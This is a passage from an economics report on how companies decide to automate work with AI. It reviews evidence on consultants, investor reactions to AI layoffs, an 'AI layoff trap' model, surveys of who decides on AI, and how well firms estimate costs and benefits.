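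The economists compared each of these firms with a weighted mix of firms that had not hired the consultancies but had followed a similar path beforehand. Over five years, the clients' value added per worker rose by 3.6 percent relative to the comparison group. Employment fell by about 2.5 percent and value added rose by about 1 percent, but neither change was statistically significant. Average wages rose by about 2.7 percent.

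Dismissals increased slightly, and the firms used fewer temporary agency workers. Labour's share of value added did not fall, and profitability hardly changed. These results count against the view, which 45 percent of the academics had held, that consultants mainly help owners take money from workers.

The rise in average wages doesn't mean that each worker got a raise. The average would also have gone up if the people who left had been badly paid. If the estimates are right, this can't explain the whole rise, because even if the 2.5 percent who left had earned nothing, the average for everyone else would have risen by only 2.6 percent. The firms may also have replaced some lower-paid workers with higher-paid ones, which would raise both average wages and productivity.

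A bigger problem is that the firms chose when to hire consultants. A new chief executive who has decided to reorganise the company may hire McKinsey at the same time, and productivity might have improved without the consultants. Bijnens and colleagues say that their results may partly reflect such timing.

A randomised trial in Mexico avoids this problem. Firms offered a consultant became more productive than a control group of 282 companies, according to Kellogg Insight's *What a Difference a Year with a Consultant Makes*. Over the next five years, the average firm that had received consulting increased its staff by 57 percent and its total wages by 72 percent, which implies that average pay rose by nearly 10 percent. The average control firm stayed about the same size. The firms in the trial were small and probably had more basic things to fix than the big Belgian clients did.

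Neither study measured automation. Bijnens and colleagues found no large shift away from in-house labour, which counts against the idea that strategy consultants mainly persuade firms to replace people with machines. But they left out Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, and their data end before most firms could buy AI agents. The evidence is strongest against the most cynical view, that consultants sell fashions that have no lasting effect. It doesn't show whether today's advice to automate is any good.

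### Whether investors reward job cuts

Executives of listed companies often own shares in their company and can lose their jobs if the share price falls far enough. If investors reward companies for replacing people with AI, executives have a reason to do it, or at least announce it, before they know whether the AI works.

Mark Ma, who studies how technology changes businesses, and his colleagues examined hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements by US public companies over five years. They found that as announcements of AI investments became more frequent, so did announcements of AI-related job cuts, as Ma explains in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026). Ma thinks this is because managers who have spent heavily on AI are under pressure to show a return, and cutting payroll is a quick way to produce one. Some companies cut jobs first to free up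 money for AI.

If the layoff announcements were meant to impress investors, they had little success. The average share-price reaction was close to zero, and in more than half of the cases the reaction was negative or close to zero. Block's shares, however, jumped.

An average share price reaction near zero is low given how much the announced cuts could save. Suppose a company worth €10 billion announces that AI will replace 1,000 people who cost €80,000 each. Saving €80 million a year forever is worth €1 billion at a discount rate of 8 percent. If the news surprised investors completely and they fully believed it, the shares should rise by about 10 percent, before taxes and severance pay. If the shares don't move, investors may have already expected the cuts, may doubt that the savings will last, or may see the cuts as a sign that business is bad.

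CNBC's longer-term count looks worse for the companies, but we can learn very little from it about the layoffs. By May 15, 2026, 13 of 23 companies that had linked layoffs to AI were trading below their share price on the day of the announcement, according to Briefs.co's *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026). Those 13 had fallen by about 25 percent on average. But 23 coin tosses would give at least 13 heads about a third of the time, and the count doesn't adjust for how the rest of the market or each company's industry performed.

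Some of these layoffs may have had little to do with AI. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) describes "AI washing", in which executives credit AI with job cuts they would have made anyway, and cites news coverage suggesting that share prices often rise as a result. Ma's average suggests that share prices usually don't rise. But executives decide before they see the market's reaction, and a few famous successes like Block's may be enough to persuade them that their own share price will rise. A worried executive also has to consider what would happen if she announced no cuts when everyone expected them, which no study of announcements can measure directly.

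Surveys show that investors are impatient. In late 2025, the advisory firm Teneo surveyed more than 350 chief executives of public companies and 400 institutional investors. *CEOs Will Keep Spending On AI Despite Poor Returns* (Mousicos, 2025) reports that 84 percent of the chief executives of the largest companies thought AI projects would take more than six months to bring returns, while 53 percent of the investors expected returns within six months. That is very fast, since even O2's software robots, which the company considered a great success, reportedly took 12 months to earn back their cost.

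Fewer than half of the AI projects in Teneo's survey had returned more than they cost, yet 68 percent of the chief executives planned to spend more. A year later, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG surveyed 400 chief executives of large companies. Nearly four in five said AI remained a top investment priority, but only 9 percent said current models had transformed their organisation, according to Marketplace's *CEOs keep spending big on AI, new KPMG survey finds* (2026). Tim Walsh, the head of KPMG in the United States, said companies and investors may have expected immediate returns a year earlier and had since learned that it was more complicated. (KPMG earns money by helping with the complications.)

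None of this proves that investors drive the spending, because an executive who expects a large return in three years would also keep investing through a bad first year. Investor pressure is a more convincing explanation for job cuts made before the AI can do the work. Such cuts may be fairly common, since the research firm Forrester says that 55 percent of employers regret cutting jobs for AI (Stan, 2026, *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*).

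### The AI layoff trap

Firms could also all automate and regret it without copying anyone or trying to please investors. In the model that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call the AI layoff trap, workers are also customers. A firm that replaces its workers keeps all the savings on wages, but when those workers spend less, all the firms in the market share the loss in sales.

Let $s$ be the saving from automating one job, which is the wage minus the cost of the AI. The market as a whole loses sales of

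$$\ell=\lambda\,(1-\eta)\,w$$

for each job that a firm automates. Here $w$ is the wage, $\eta$ is the share of lost income that the worker replaces through a new job or benefits, and $\lambda$ is the share of income that workers spend on this market's products. With $N$ identical firms, each loses $\ell/N$. If all jobs are equally easy to automate, a firm gains from automating when $s>\ell/N$, but the firms gain as a group only when $s>\ell$. The trap is the range in between:

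$$\frac{\ell}{N}<s<\ell$$

Take two firms with 100 workers each, who earn €50,000 a year. AI can do each job for €30,000, so a firm that automates completely saves €2 million. Laid-off workers replace 20 percent of their income and so lose €40,000 each. They would have spent 75 percent of that, or €30,000, at these two firms. One firm's layoffs therefore cost the market €3 million in sales, or €1.5 million per firm. If each firm starts with a profit of €4 million, the possible results are:

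| | Firm B keeps its workers | Firm B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps its workers** | A earns €4.0m, B earns €4.0m | A earns €2.5m, B earns €4.5m |
| **Firm A automates** | A earns €4.5m, B earns €2.5m | A earns €3.0m, B earns €3.0m |

Whatever B does, A earns €500,000 more by automating, and the same is true for B. So both automate and earn €3 million each, although they would have earned €4 million each if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and knowing about it doesn't help the firms, because each would still gain from breaking a promise to keep its workers.

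In this example, A gains the same amount from automating whether or not B automates. The firms are cutting costs, as in the economists' usual explanation, and the model adds a reason why this could turn out badly for all of them. An executive who says "we have to do it because our rivals are doing it" is therefore not describing the basic trap. Rivalry matters more in an extension of the model where AI also lets a firm produce more. Each firm then automates further to take customers from the others, but because they all do it, none of them gains any.

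The result depends on several assumptions, including that laid-off workers stay poor. If they replace more than about 47 percent of their lost income, the two firms earn more when both automate than when neither does. If workers found better-paid jobs, so that $\eta$ was above 1, firms would tend to automate too little, because each would get only part of the extra spending.

The example also assumes that AI is only moderately cheap. If it cost €15,000 per job instead of €30,000, each firm would save €3.5 million and earn €4.5 million after both automated. The workers would still be worse off, but the owners would not regret automating.

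The trap partly returns if some jobs are harder to automate than others. In an example where AI costs €15,000 per job and the extra cost of fitting it into the firm rises steadily from zero for the easiest job to €40,000 for the hardest, each firm would automate half of its jobs. Their combined profit would be highest if each automated only an eighth. With the paper's illustrative numbers, firms in a market with very many competitors automate twice as much as would be best for them as a group.

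If the two firms merged, the new company would compare a saving of €20,000 per job with lost sales of €30,000 and keep its workers. Adding more competitors makes the trap worse because each firm bears a smaller share of the lost sales.

It is hard to think of two real firms whose workers spend 75 percent of their income on those firms' products. Call-centre employees buy almost nothing from call centres. If they spent 1 percent of their income there, the lost sales would be €400 per job instead of €30,000, and the call centres would have no reason to hold back from automating, even as a group. Landlords and supermarkets would lose the income instead. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at a single market understates the problem, since layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others. They may be right, but the relevant market is then more or less the whole economy, where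 governments and central banks can do a lot to support spending.

The paper's measures of profits and wages also leave out a benefit to people who keep their jobs. The firms produce as much as before, and the fall in demand lowers prices, so these people can buy more with the same pay.

In the model, a tax on each automated job removes the trap if it equals the loss that a firm imposes on its rivals, which is €15,000 in the two-firm example. Falling wages, new competitors and profit-sharing with workers don't remove it. A universal basic income doesn't change the decision to automate, because it adds the same amount to a firm's sales whether or not the firm automates. In Forward Future's *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*, a basic-income campaigner likes the core idea but disputes this conclusion, and the paper says its finding shouldn't be taken as a verdict on every form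 of basic income.

The trap is a possibility that nobody has yet observed. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that its clearest sign would be falling profits during mass layoffs, and that layoffs have not yet been large or fast enough to test this. Even if profits did fall, the cause might be that competition had forced firms to pass their savings on to customers. Stronger evidence would be sales falling most at the businesses where the laid-off workers used to shop.

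## Who holds the decision on AI in companies today

Surveys on AI disagree widely about who in a company decides what to automate. Knowing who decides helps show whether investors, rival departments or ordinary cost estimates matter most. A chief executive worried about her share price would probably automate different things from a head of accounts worried about a backlog.

### How often the chief executive decides

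*As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), from the consulting firm Boston Consulting Group (BCG), gives the highest estimate. *Too Many Stakeholders Are Spoiling The AI Broth* (2026), from the research firm Verdantix, gives a lower one. The two lowest are in *C-Suite Executives Dominate AI Decision-Making as Strategy Becomes Priority* (2025) and *Technical Leaders Own 72% of Enterprise AI Purchasing Power* (2025), both from the technology research firm Futurum.

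| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Chief executive in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCG, January 2026 | 640 chief executives | Their own level of involvement in AI decisions | 72% |
| Verdantix, August 2026 | 306 leaders responsible for AI strategy | The final decision on major AI investments | 40% |
| Futurum, data from late 2024 | 876 executives | Who primarily decides on purchasing and implementing AI software and infrastructure | 22.8% |
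| Futurum, data from early 2025 | 838 organisations | Who has the main authority over AI software tools and infrastructure | 11% |

BCG asked chief executives about themselves. Half of them believed their job depended on getting AI right, so they had a reason not to say someone else was in charge. If BCG and Verdantix had asked the same question at similar companies, nearly half of the chief executives who called themselves the main decision maker would have been wrong.

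Other executives also tend to see themselves as leading on AI. In a Gartner survey of 504 data and analytics leaders in late 2024, 70 percent had primary responsibility for their organisation's AI strategy and operating model, according to Channel Post MEA's *70% of CDAOs Primarily Responsible For Drafting AI Strategy*. In IBM's *As AI Scales Enterprise-Wide, CFOs Play an Expanded Role in Transformation* (2026), 62 percent of 1,500 finance chiefs said their role had expanded into leading technology or AI strategy. Yet when Futurum asked who had main authority over AI purchases, the finance chief accounted for only 7 percent of answers.

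If BCG's and Gartner's answers had come from the same companies, the chief executive and the data chief would both have claimed the leading role in at least 42 percent of them. Both could be right, since a data chief can write a strategy that the chief executive then approves. But some executives are probably exaggerating.

BCG also reports that the share of chief executives who call themselves the main decision maker has doubled in a year, and concludes that they are taking over from heads of IT. But the earlier survey, described by BCG (2025), covered 19 countries and regions and 12 industries, while the later one covered 16 countries and regions and nine industries. The different mix of companies could explain some of the increase, but probably not all of it.

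Futurum's two surveys are harder to reconcile. The chief executive's share of decisions fell by half between late 2024 and early 2025, far more than chance would explain in random samples of this size. Futurum described the first result as a shift from technical implementation to business strategy and the second, six months later, as a victory of technical expertise over business authority. Companies can hardly have reorganised that fast, and top executives as a group made about 77 percent of the decisions both times. The first survey was about AI software and tools and the second about AI platforms, so perhaps more engineers answered the second and named their own bosses.

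### Chief AI officers

Many companies now have a chief AI officer, an executive responsible for AI across the whole company, but estimates of how many differ a lot. IBM's *Chief AI Officers cut through complexity to create new paths to value* found one at 26 percent of more than 2,300 organisations in early 2025, up from 11 percent in 2023. A year later, IBM's *Only 25% of workers are using AI* (2026), based on a survey of more than 2,000 chief executives, put the share at 76 percent. Verdantix's figure for 2026 is 48 percent. Companies may have created the post very quickly, or many of the chief executives surveyed may have counted anyone who leads AI work.

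Chief AI officers usually don't have the final say on major AI investments. Only 4 percent of Verdantix's respondents named the chief AI officer as the final decision maker, or about one in twelve of those at companies that have one.

IBM's *Chief AI Officers See Where AI Creates Value* (2026) is the largest survey of AI executives. IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 executives in 33 countries and regions between April and June 2026. Only 18 percent had full control over AI investment decisions. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) reports that even fewer, 15 percent, had full authority over how AI affects the workforce.

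In IBM's survey a year earlier, 61 percent of chief AI officers controlled their organisation's AI budget. Their power probably didn't collapse in the meantime. "Full control" is a strict test that many finance chiefs would also fail, since an executive can control a budget and still need approval for any large project. The 2026 survey also included heads of AI and similar leaders, some of whom are likely to be less senior.

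In the same survey, IBM picked out a "high-impact" group of AI leaders whose organisations reported better results. In that group, 96 percent said they cut or stop initiatives that fail to deliver, even when a senior executive sponsors them, compared with 46 percent of everyone else. At many companies, a powerful sponsor can apparently keep a failing AI project going, as the bargaining view would predict. The comparison between the groups is weaker evidence, because the same people rated both their results and their management, and someone who is generous about one will tend to be generous about the other.

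### When nobody is clearly in charge

When asked which role "primarily decides," people will name one even at a company where nobody really knows. The leadership consultancy Pearl Meyer instead asked whether ownership was clear. In *AI Execution Puts Executive Confidence to the Test* (Thies and Jayne, 2026), 48 percent of 116 directors, executives and managers agreed with the statement "Our organization consistently has clear executive ownership for AI-related decisions." Agreement was lowest among top executives, at 34 percent, and higher among board members (53 percent) and people below the top level (57 percent).

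Top executives' doubts about who is in charge are worrying because one would expect them to know best, but the groups are small. The percentages correspond to about 12 of 35 top executives, 10 of 19 board members and 26 of 46 others. The difference between top executives and the people below them is only slightly larger than chance would easily produce, and the difference between top executives and board members could well be due to chance.

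An earlier Pearl Meyer poll is even weaker evidence. *While AI Is Advancing, Leadership Systems Are Not* (Jayne and Thies, 2026) reports that 90 percent of directors wanted AI management to rest with top executives or the level just below, while top executives were split. Only 11 directors took part, and the question was about which level of leadership needs the most attention and capability to manage AI, not who should decide.

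Larger surveys suggest that the problem is real, though perhaps less common. In IBM's survey of AI leaders, 61 percent said that their company had defined who may make which AI decisions and applied the rules consistently. The other 39 percent didn't say so. Unclear responsibility also makes it harder to learn from mistakes. In *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026), Brad Jayne, who co-wrote both Pearl Meyer reports, says he worries about "finger pointing" once companies have to justify what they spent.

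### Strategy, purchase and use

Much of the disagreement between the surveys disappears if "the decision on AI" is several decisions. For example, a chief executive might announce that every department must use AI agents by the end of the year. The head of IT then chooses a supplier, the head of accounts chooses invoices as the first task, and a clerk finds that the agent misreads handwritten delivery notes and goes back to typing those herself. Each of the four has decided something about automation and could honestly claim a large part in it.

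Chief executives seem to have the most influence at the first step, setting the goal. IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 technology executives, and 80 percent said their chief executive was pushing for an AI transformation. A chief executive who sets this goal could call herself the main decision maker in BCG's survey, while her colleagues could name the technology chief in Futurum's because he chooses the software.

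Departments also spend their own budgets on AI. Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 people at organisations with revenue of at least $50 million and found that function heads had spent an average of 12 percent of their budgets on AI in 2025. About 11 percent of organisations didn't know what the function had spent. Verdantix found that AI funding is moving into central technology departments faster than decision-making authority is.

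In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, 32 percent said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the same thing with AI coding agents (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). When a company builds software this way, its engineers make choices it would otherwise have left to a vendor, and its purchasing department has less to review.

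On the whole, the surveys fit a division of labour in which chief executives set the direction and approve the largest investments, technical executives choose most products, and departments choose many of the tasks. The surveys are poor evidence of how much weight each group has, because most come from firms that sell AI products or advice. These firms chose the questions and the headlines, and their conclusions often match what they sell, though the percentages may still be accurate. BCG advises chief executives and tells them to "act decisively". Pearl Meyer sells leadership advice and calls AI "a leadership test, not a technology project". Futurum uses its findings to tell AI vendors whom to sell to.

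### Employees who use AI without approval

A clerk automates a small part of her job when she pastes a supplier's complaint into a chatbot on her phone and copies the answer into an email. This costs the company nothing, so she needs no budget or business case. Legal staff can't check where the supplier's data went, and her manager may notice only that she answers complaints faster.

IT departments call technology they haven't approved "shadow IT". In IBM's survey of technology executives, 70 percent said teams across the business were deploying technology faster than IT could track, and two-thirds said they were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control. Their complaint is plausible, given how Telefónica O2's back office started using robots, although these executives have an obvious reason to complain about other departments, and a manager may have approved some of what they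 can't track.

Some IT chiefs have stopped trying to forbid shadow IT. Chris Pesola, chief information officer of the American engineering company Roush, told IBM that he wants to know about it and help the teams behind it rather than eliminate it.

Unapproved use is hard to measure. IBM's survey of chief executives found that only 25 percent of workers regularly use AI in their jobs, but chief executives can't easily track AI use on workers' own phones. Employees who fear a reprimand may also not report their use in a company survey.

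Employees can also slow the adoption of AI that their company wants them to use. In a Gartner (2025) survey of 2,986 employees, 37 percent said they didn't use AI available to them because their co-workers weren't using it. A few respected colleagues may therefore have more influence over whether a department uses AI than the executives who bought it.

### What happened when a company set a usage target

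Some managers require employees to use AI a certain number of times. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied such a target at a large Chinese medical device maker, which they gave the pseudonym MedTech Corp. In March 2025, the company gave its roughly 5,000 employees outside production an AI assistant that could search technical documents, customer records and regulations. A salesperson could prepare for a hospital visit with it in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. Only 14.8 percent of employees tried it in the first month.

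The chief executive's office then ordered everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target got a warning the first time and paid a fine of 200 yuan, about 2 percent of average monthly pay, if they missed it again. By the end of June, after three months of the compulsory target, the share who had used the assistant at least once had risen sharply to 59 percent, but about four in ten had still not submitted a query.

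Many of the others met the requirement and then stopped. Of the monthly totals above zero, 12 percent were exactly 200 and 95 percent were no higher than 220. Use rose sharply in the last days of each month. The researchers could read every query and used an AI model to judge whether each one related to the employee's work. The model's judgments largely matched those of human judges on a sample of 1,000. By this measure, 31 percent of queries were unrelated to work or exactly repeated one the same person had already submitted that month. People in the technology industry call this kind of padding "tokenmaxxing", after the tokens, or pieces of text, that an AI model processes.

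In July, after employees complained that the target took too much time, headquarters lowered it to 100 without first looking at the queries, although the system had stored all of them. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and branches understood it differently. Nineteen branches switched at once, others switched later, and 15 were still enforcing the old target in December.

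This confusion let the researchers compare branches with different targets in the same month. They estimated

$$Y_{ijt}=\alpha_i+\lambda_t+\beta\,\text{LowerTarget}_{jt}+\varepsilon_{ijt}$$

where $Y_{ijt}$ is, for example, the number of queries that employee $i$ in branch $j$ submitted in month $t$. The term $\alpha_i$ captures lasting differences between employees, and $\lambda_t$ captures anything that affected all branches that month. LowerTarget is 1 once a branch has switched to 100 queries and 0 before that, and $\varepsilon_{ijt}$ is whatever remains unexplained. The effect of the lower target is $\beta$. If queries fell by 35 per employee in branches that switched and by 6 in branches that didn't, $\beta$ would be about −29.

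The lower target reduced use by 28.7 queries per employee each month, or 30 percent, and 26 of those were repeated or unrelated to work. Other work-related queries fell by 2.7, which could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 12 to a gain of about 6. Even employees who had tried the assistant before it became compulsory submitted fewer useless queries afterwards.

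Sales rose by 7 percent among the more than 500 salespeople whose results the researchers could see. This is surprisingly large, because if each abandoned query had taken two minutes, the average employee would have saved only about an hour a month, less than 1 percent of working time. Gong and colleagues suggest that the last-minute rush to meet the higher target may have kept salespeople from selling at the end of the month, and that salespeople may also have put the assistant to better use. The evidence that employees padded their numbers is much stronger than the evidence for the sales increase, which comes from only eight branches and has an uncertainty range of roughly 1 to 13 percent.

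Branches also weren't assigned their targets at random. A branch with a more attentive personnel office might have both acted on the memo sooner and managed its salespeople better. But the branches that switched had followed similar trends to the others beforehand, and neither their staff nor their earlier AI use predicted when they would switch. The study also compares a high target with a lower one, so it doesn't show how the company would have done with no target after the first month.

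At MedTech Corp, the chief executive's office required people to use the AI assistant and set a numerical target. Local personnel staff decided which target applied, and employees decided whether the assistant did any of their work. A survey of top executives would have missed most of this, because the chief executive could truthfully have said that his office made the main decisions on AI. A count of queries would also have missed most of it.

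### How to find out who decides

Approval records would be better evidence than executives' descriptions of their own role. For a random sample of AI projects, researchers could note who proposed each one, which alternatives anyone considered, who changed the plan, and who rejected it. The rejections and changes matter most, because an executive who approves every proposal unaltered has less influence than her title suggests, unless people propose only what they already know she wants. Login and network traffic records could show how much AI use began before anyone approved it, though not what people do on their own phones.

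A survey could also put the same questions to the chief executive, the head of IT, a department head and a few employees at each company. It should ask about one recent project instead of AI in general, with separate questions about who set the goal, who chose the product, who chose the task and who could have stopped it. Suppose 72 percent of chief executives said they had made the main decision, but only 45 percent of their colleagues agreed. The 27-point difference would roughly measure how much chief executives overstate their role, or how much their colleagues understate it.

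Researchers could measure the effect of wording by asking a random half of the companies who decides on "AI strategy" and the other half who decides on "AI purchases". If the chief executive's share were about the same in both halves, wording would explain little of the gap between BCG's 72 percent and Futurum's 11 percent. The most likely explanations would then be that respondents overstate their own role and that the surveys covered different companies.

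## How much decision makers know about costs and benefits

To compare the full cost of automating work with the cost of having people do it, a company needs about ten numbers. It can look up wages and ask a vendor for a price, but it usually has to guess how often an AI system will make mistakes, what those mistakes will cost, and how much of the work the system can handle. Many companies also don't know how often their own employees make mistakes, because they haven't kept count.

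The expected-return view can hold even if managers don't fully know the costs and benefits, because competition may favour the firms that happen to guess right. But that process takes years, and AI can change a great deal within months. Managers' beliefs about the technology therefore matter more for decisions about AI agents than they did for older machines such as lathes.

### An experiment with German tax advisers

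Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, tested whether employers change their plans when they learn more about automation. Between November 2024 and April 2025, they emailed invitations to everyone on Germany's official register of tax advisers, at more than 80,000 addresses. After removing retired people, professors and implausible answers, they had 1,736 respondents. The typical firm had nine employees and revenue of about €1 million. Three-quarters of respondents were self-employed, so many were planning for their own business.

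The researchers asked respondents what share of the core tasks in four occupations a machine could already do. They then randomly assigned the respondents to four roughly equal groups. One group saw only its own answers again. The other three also saw experts' figures, one group for tax clerks and certified tax assistants, another for tax advisers and auditors, and the third for all four occupations. Everyone then gave a new estimate.

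The experts work for the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. They list an occupation's core tasks and count how many a computer or computer-controlled machine could do fully automatically with existing technology.

| Occupation | Experts' figure | Respondents whose first estimate was lower | Average rise after seeing all four figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 99.3% | 13.1 points |
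| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 93.9% | 12.2 points |
| Tax adviser | 62% | 97.7% | 9.1 points |
| Auditor | 57% | 89.1% | 9.3 points |

The 99.3 percent for tax clerks means little by itself, because no guess could be higher than 100 percent. But the great majority of guesses for the other three occupations were also below the experts' estimates.

The researchers treat learning as a weighted average of what people believed before and what the experts told them:

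$$\text{new estimate}=(1-k)\times\text{old estimate}+k\times\text{experts' figure}$$

Here $k$ is the learning rate. An employer who first said 40 percent for tax clerks and then moved up by 13 points would have a $k$ of about 0.22. If people learn in this way, those who start furthest from the experts should move the most, and for clerks and assistants they did. Nearly all the respondents were tax advisers, and for that job the learning rate was indistinguishable from zero. They raised their estimates, but those who had started lowest didn't clearly move further than the rest. People who saw figures only for advisers and auditors also raised their estimates for clerks, so many seem to have concluded that machines can generally do more than they had thought.

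The researchers then asked about the firm's plans, mostly for the next three years. They estimated how much an average-sized rise in beliefs changed each answer.

| Plan or expectation | Average without the experts' figures | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to adopt AI | 71% of firms | +9.4 points |
| Plans further training for staff | 76% of firms | about +5 points |
| Revenue growth | 12.2% | +1.6 points |
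| Profit growth | 10.4% | +2.6 points |
| Wage growth | 6.3% | +0.3 points |
| Change in costs | 1.7% | −0.6 points (could be chance) |
| Hiring, as a share of staff | 13.6% | no clear change |
| Dismissals, as a share of staff | 23.1% | no clear change |

Employers who came to believe that machines could do more of their clerks' work planned to buy AI and expected to earn more, but they didn't plan to employ fewer clerks. The German market for tax advice helps explain this. A government fee schedule fixes the price of many services, and there were more than three vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk in 2023. Employers expected each clerk's hour to bring in more revenue, presumably because the same clerks could serve more clients. Some also wrote that clients want to talk to a person, and a few clients still bring a year's receipts in a shoebox. In an industry with falling prices and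 plenty of applicants, the same news might well have led to job cuts.

The evidence on jobs is weaker than the researchers suggest. They checked the stated plans against job advertisements from April to August 2025 and found a rise of 0.15 percentage points in the share of firms advertising, with an uncertainty range from −0.19 to +0.50. They say this rules out even moderate effects, but only 1.3 percent of firms would have advertised a job in those months anyway, so the range includes anything from a fall of about 15 percent to a rise of nearly 40 percent. The average for dismissals is also surprisingly high for a trade that is short of staff. Some respondents may have counted people who would retire or leave voluntarily, although the question was meant to exclude them.

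Respondents may overstate their plans to adopt AI, especially just after a researcher has shown them that they underestimate it. As a stricter test, the researchers offered respondents who hadn't heard of any AI tools for tax work a link to information about them. Showing respondents the experts' figures raised the share who clicked by 2.4 percentage points, from 81 percent. The effect was small, though the high starting share left little room for a larger one.

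It is also unclear whether the employers were wrong. The experts' figure gives every core task the same weight, whether it takes up half the week or an hour a year, and it leaves out what the machine costs. An employer who says that software could do 60 percent of a clerk's job may be taking these things into account. The experiment therefore can't show how well employers know the costs and benefits of automation, but it does show that their beliefs about the technology affect what they plan to buy, even when prices and wages stay the same. An employer with mistaken beliefs may reject a good project or approve a bad one even when applying the net present value formula correctly.

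### What executives expect from AI

*Firm Data on AI* (2026) reports on a survey that Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues ran with central banks between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia how AI had affected their own firms over the past three years, and how they expected it to affect them over the next three.

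About 69 percent of the firms used AI, but 89 percent reported no effect on productivity, defined as sales per employee. More than 90 percent reported no effect on employment. On average, executives thought AI had raised productivity by 0.29 percent. Over the next three years, they expected it to raise productivity by another 1.4 percent and reduce employment by 0.7 percent. American executives expected productivity to rise by 2.3 percent and employment to fall by 1.2 percent.

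These averages are rough because the executives only chose among five categories. The researchers counted any effect above 5 percent as 7.5 percent, and any smaller one as 2.5 percent. A quarter of the executives expected a small gain in productivity and 12 percent a large one, which gives

$$0.25\times2.5\%+0.12\times7.5\%\approx1.5\%$$

before subtracting the few who expected a loss. More than half of this comes from the 12 percent who expected a large gain. If their firms gained 20 percent instead of 7.5 percent, the average would double to about 3 percent. Most executives, 60 percent, expected no effect at all.

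Yotzov and colleagues have some confidence in these forecasts because executives on the same panels have been good at predicting their own firms' sales and employment a year ahead. Forecasting the effects of AI is harder. Next year's sales usually resemble this year's, and executives find out every year how far off their sales forecast was. But a firm's accounts don't show what sales per employee would have been without AI, so if an executive predicts a 2 percent gain and reports one three years later, the reported gain is also an estimate.

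The forecasts are also changing quickly. In early 2025, British executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.5 percent over three years, and by the following winter they expected 1.9 percent. That increase of 0.4 percentage points is larger than the whole effect they had seen so far.

Executives may expect so much more from the next three years because AI is getting better, because firms need time to reorganise around it, or because they are too optimistic. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 734 executives, favour the second explanation. They found a productivity paradox like those of earlier technologies and think it probably reflects a delay before the revenue arrives. Most firms in their survey had done little more than buy subscriptions, which would explain why the effects have been small so far but doesn't imply that they will be large later.

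Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions to about 3,000 American employees, who, unlike the executives, expected AI to raise employment at their firms, by 0.5 percent. Employees know less than executives about their firm's plans, but they may know more about which tasks the AI can't do.

Senior people also trust AI more. In August 2026, the research and media company Charter surveyed 5,002 American office workers who use AI in their jobs. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that 32.8 percent of the executives and 34.8 percent of the managers said they trusted AI more than their own judgment, compared with 16.3 percent of workers who manage nobody. Gen Z, the youngest workers, were also more sceptical, according to *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026).

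The gap between the 503 executives in the sample and ordinary workers is far too large to be chance. Trusting AI over one's own judgment is sensible if the AI is usually right, so the gap doesn't prove that executives trust it too much. Charter also didn't check whether they follow AI's advice. Executives and workers may be judging AI by different tasks. Brian Elliott, who co-wrote the report, told Peck that AI is very good at executive summaries and less good at the specific problems that workers face. He described technology executives who build a prototype with AI over a weekend and then expect their teams to turn it into a product quickly. An executive like that could approve automating invoice processing because AI summarises reports well, even though the work requires noticing when a supplier has billed twice.

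### Bills that are higher than expected

Companies don't seem to know the costs much better. The most detailed figures are in KPMG's *Global AI Pulse* (2026), a survey of 2,145 senior leaders in 20 countries in April and May 2026. In that survey, 35 percent said they could fully see what their AI systems cost to run and actively monitored those costs. Another 42 percent could see the costs to some extent, and most of the rest saw them only when the bill arrived or hardly at all. Large companies aren't necessarily better informed. Among 204 leaders of American organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, 26 percent said the costs were fully visible (KPMG, 2026).

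Nearly half of the organisations, 49 percent, had delayed or scaled back AI agents because the expected costs began to outweigh the value. This suggests that many of the original estimates were wrong, though a company would give the same answer if the costs were as planned and the benefits were disappointing. More direct evidence comes from Cawley (2026), in *Over half of businesses admit they're facing significantly higher AI costs*, published in November. In July, according to McWilliams (2026), in *EY Survey*, most senior leaders in an American survey were reconsidering their approach because of what they paid for the tokens their AI systems process. (EY, like KPMG, sells advice on such problems.)

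Ordinary software often has a fixed licence fee, whereas the bill for an AI agent usually depends on how much it reads and writes. In the earlier example, an agent cost 30 cents per invoice to run and saved the firm 20 cents per invoice after that cost. Suppose the 30 cents pays for 60,000 tokens at €5 per million. If the agent has to reread emails and retry failed steps, doubling its token use, the saving becomes a loss of 10 cents. The bill can rise even if tokens get cheaper. If the price halves but the agent uses three times as many tokens, the firm pays 50 percent more.

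Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026) found that most organisations would need several business days or longer to pause their use of AI if costs passed the approved limit.

### Why estimates are often too optimistic

Sponsors sometimes inflate the expected benefits deliberately, but honest estimates can also be too high. One reason is that companies tend to run pilots on their easiest work, as Telefónica O2 did with its first software robots. Starting with easy work is reasonable, but the results are likely to be better than the average across all the work a company might automate.

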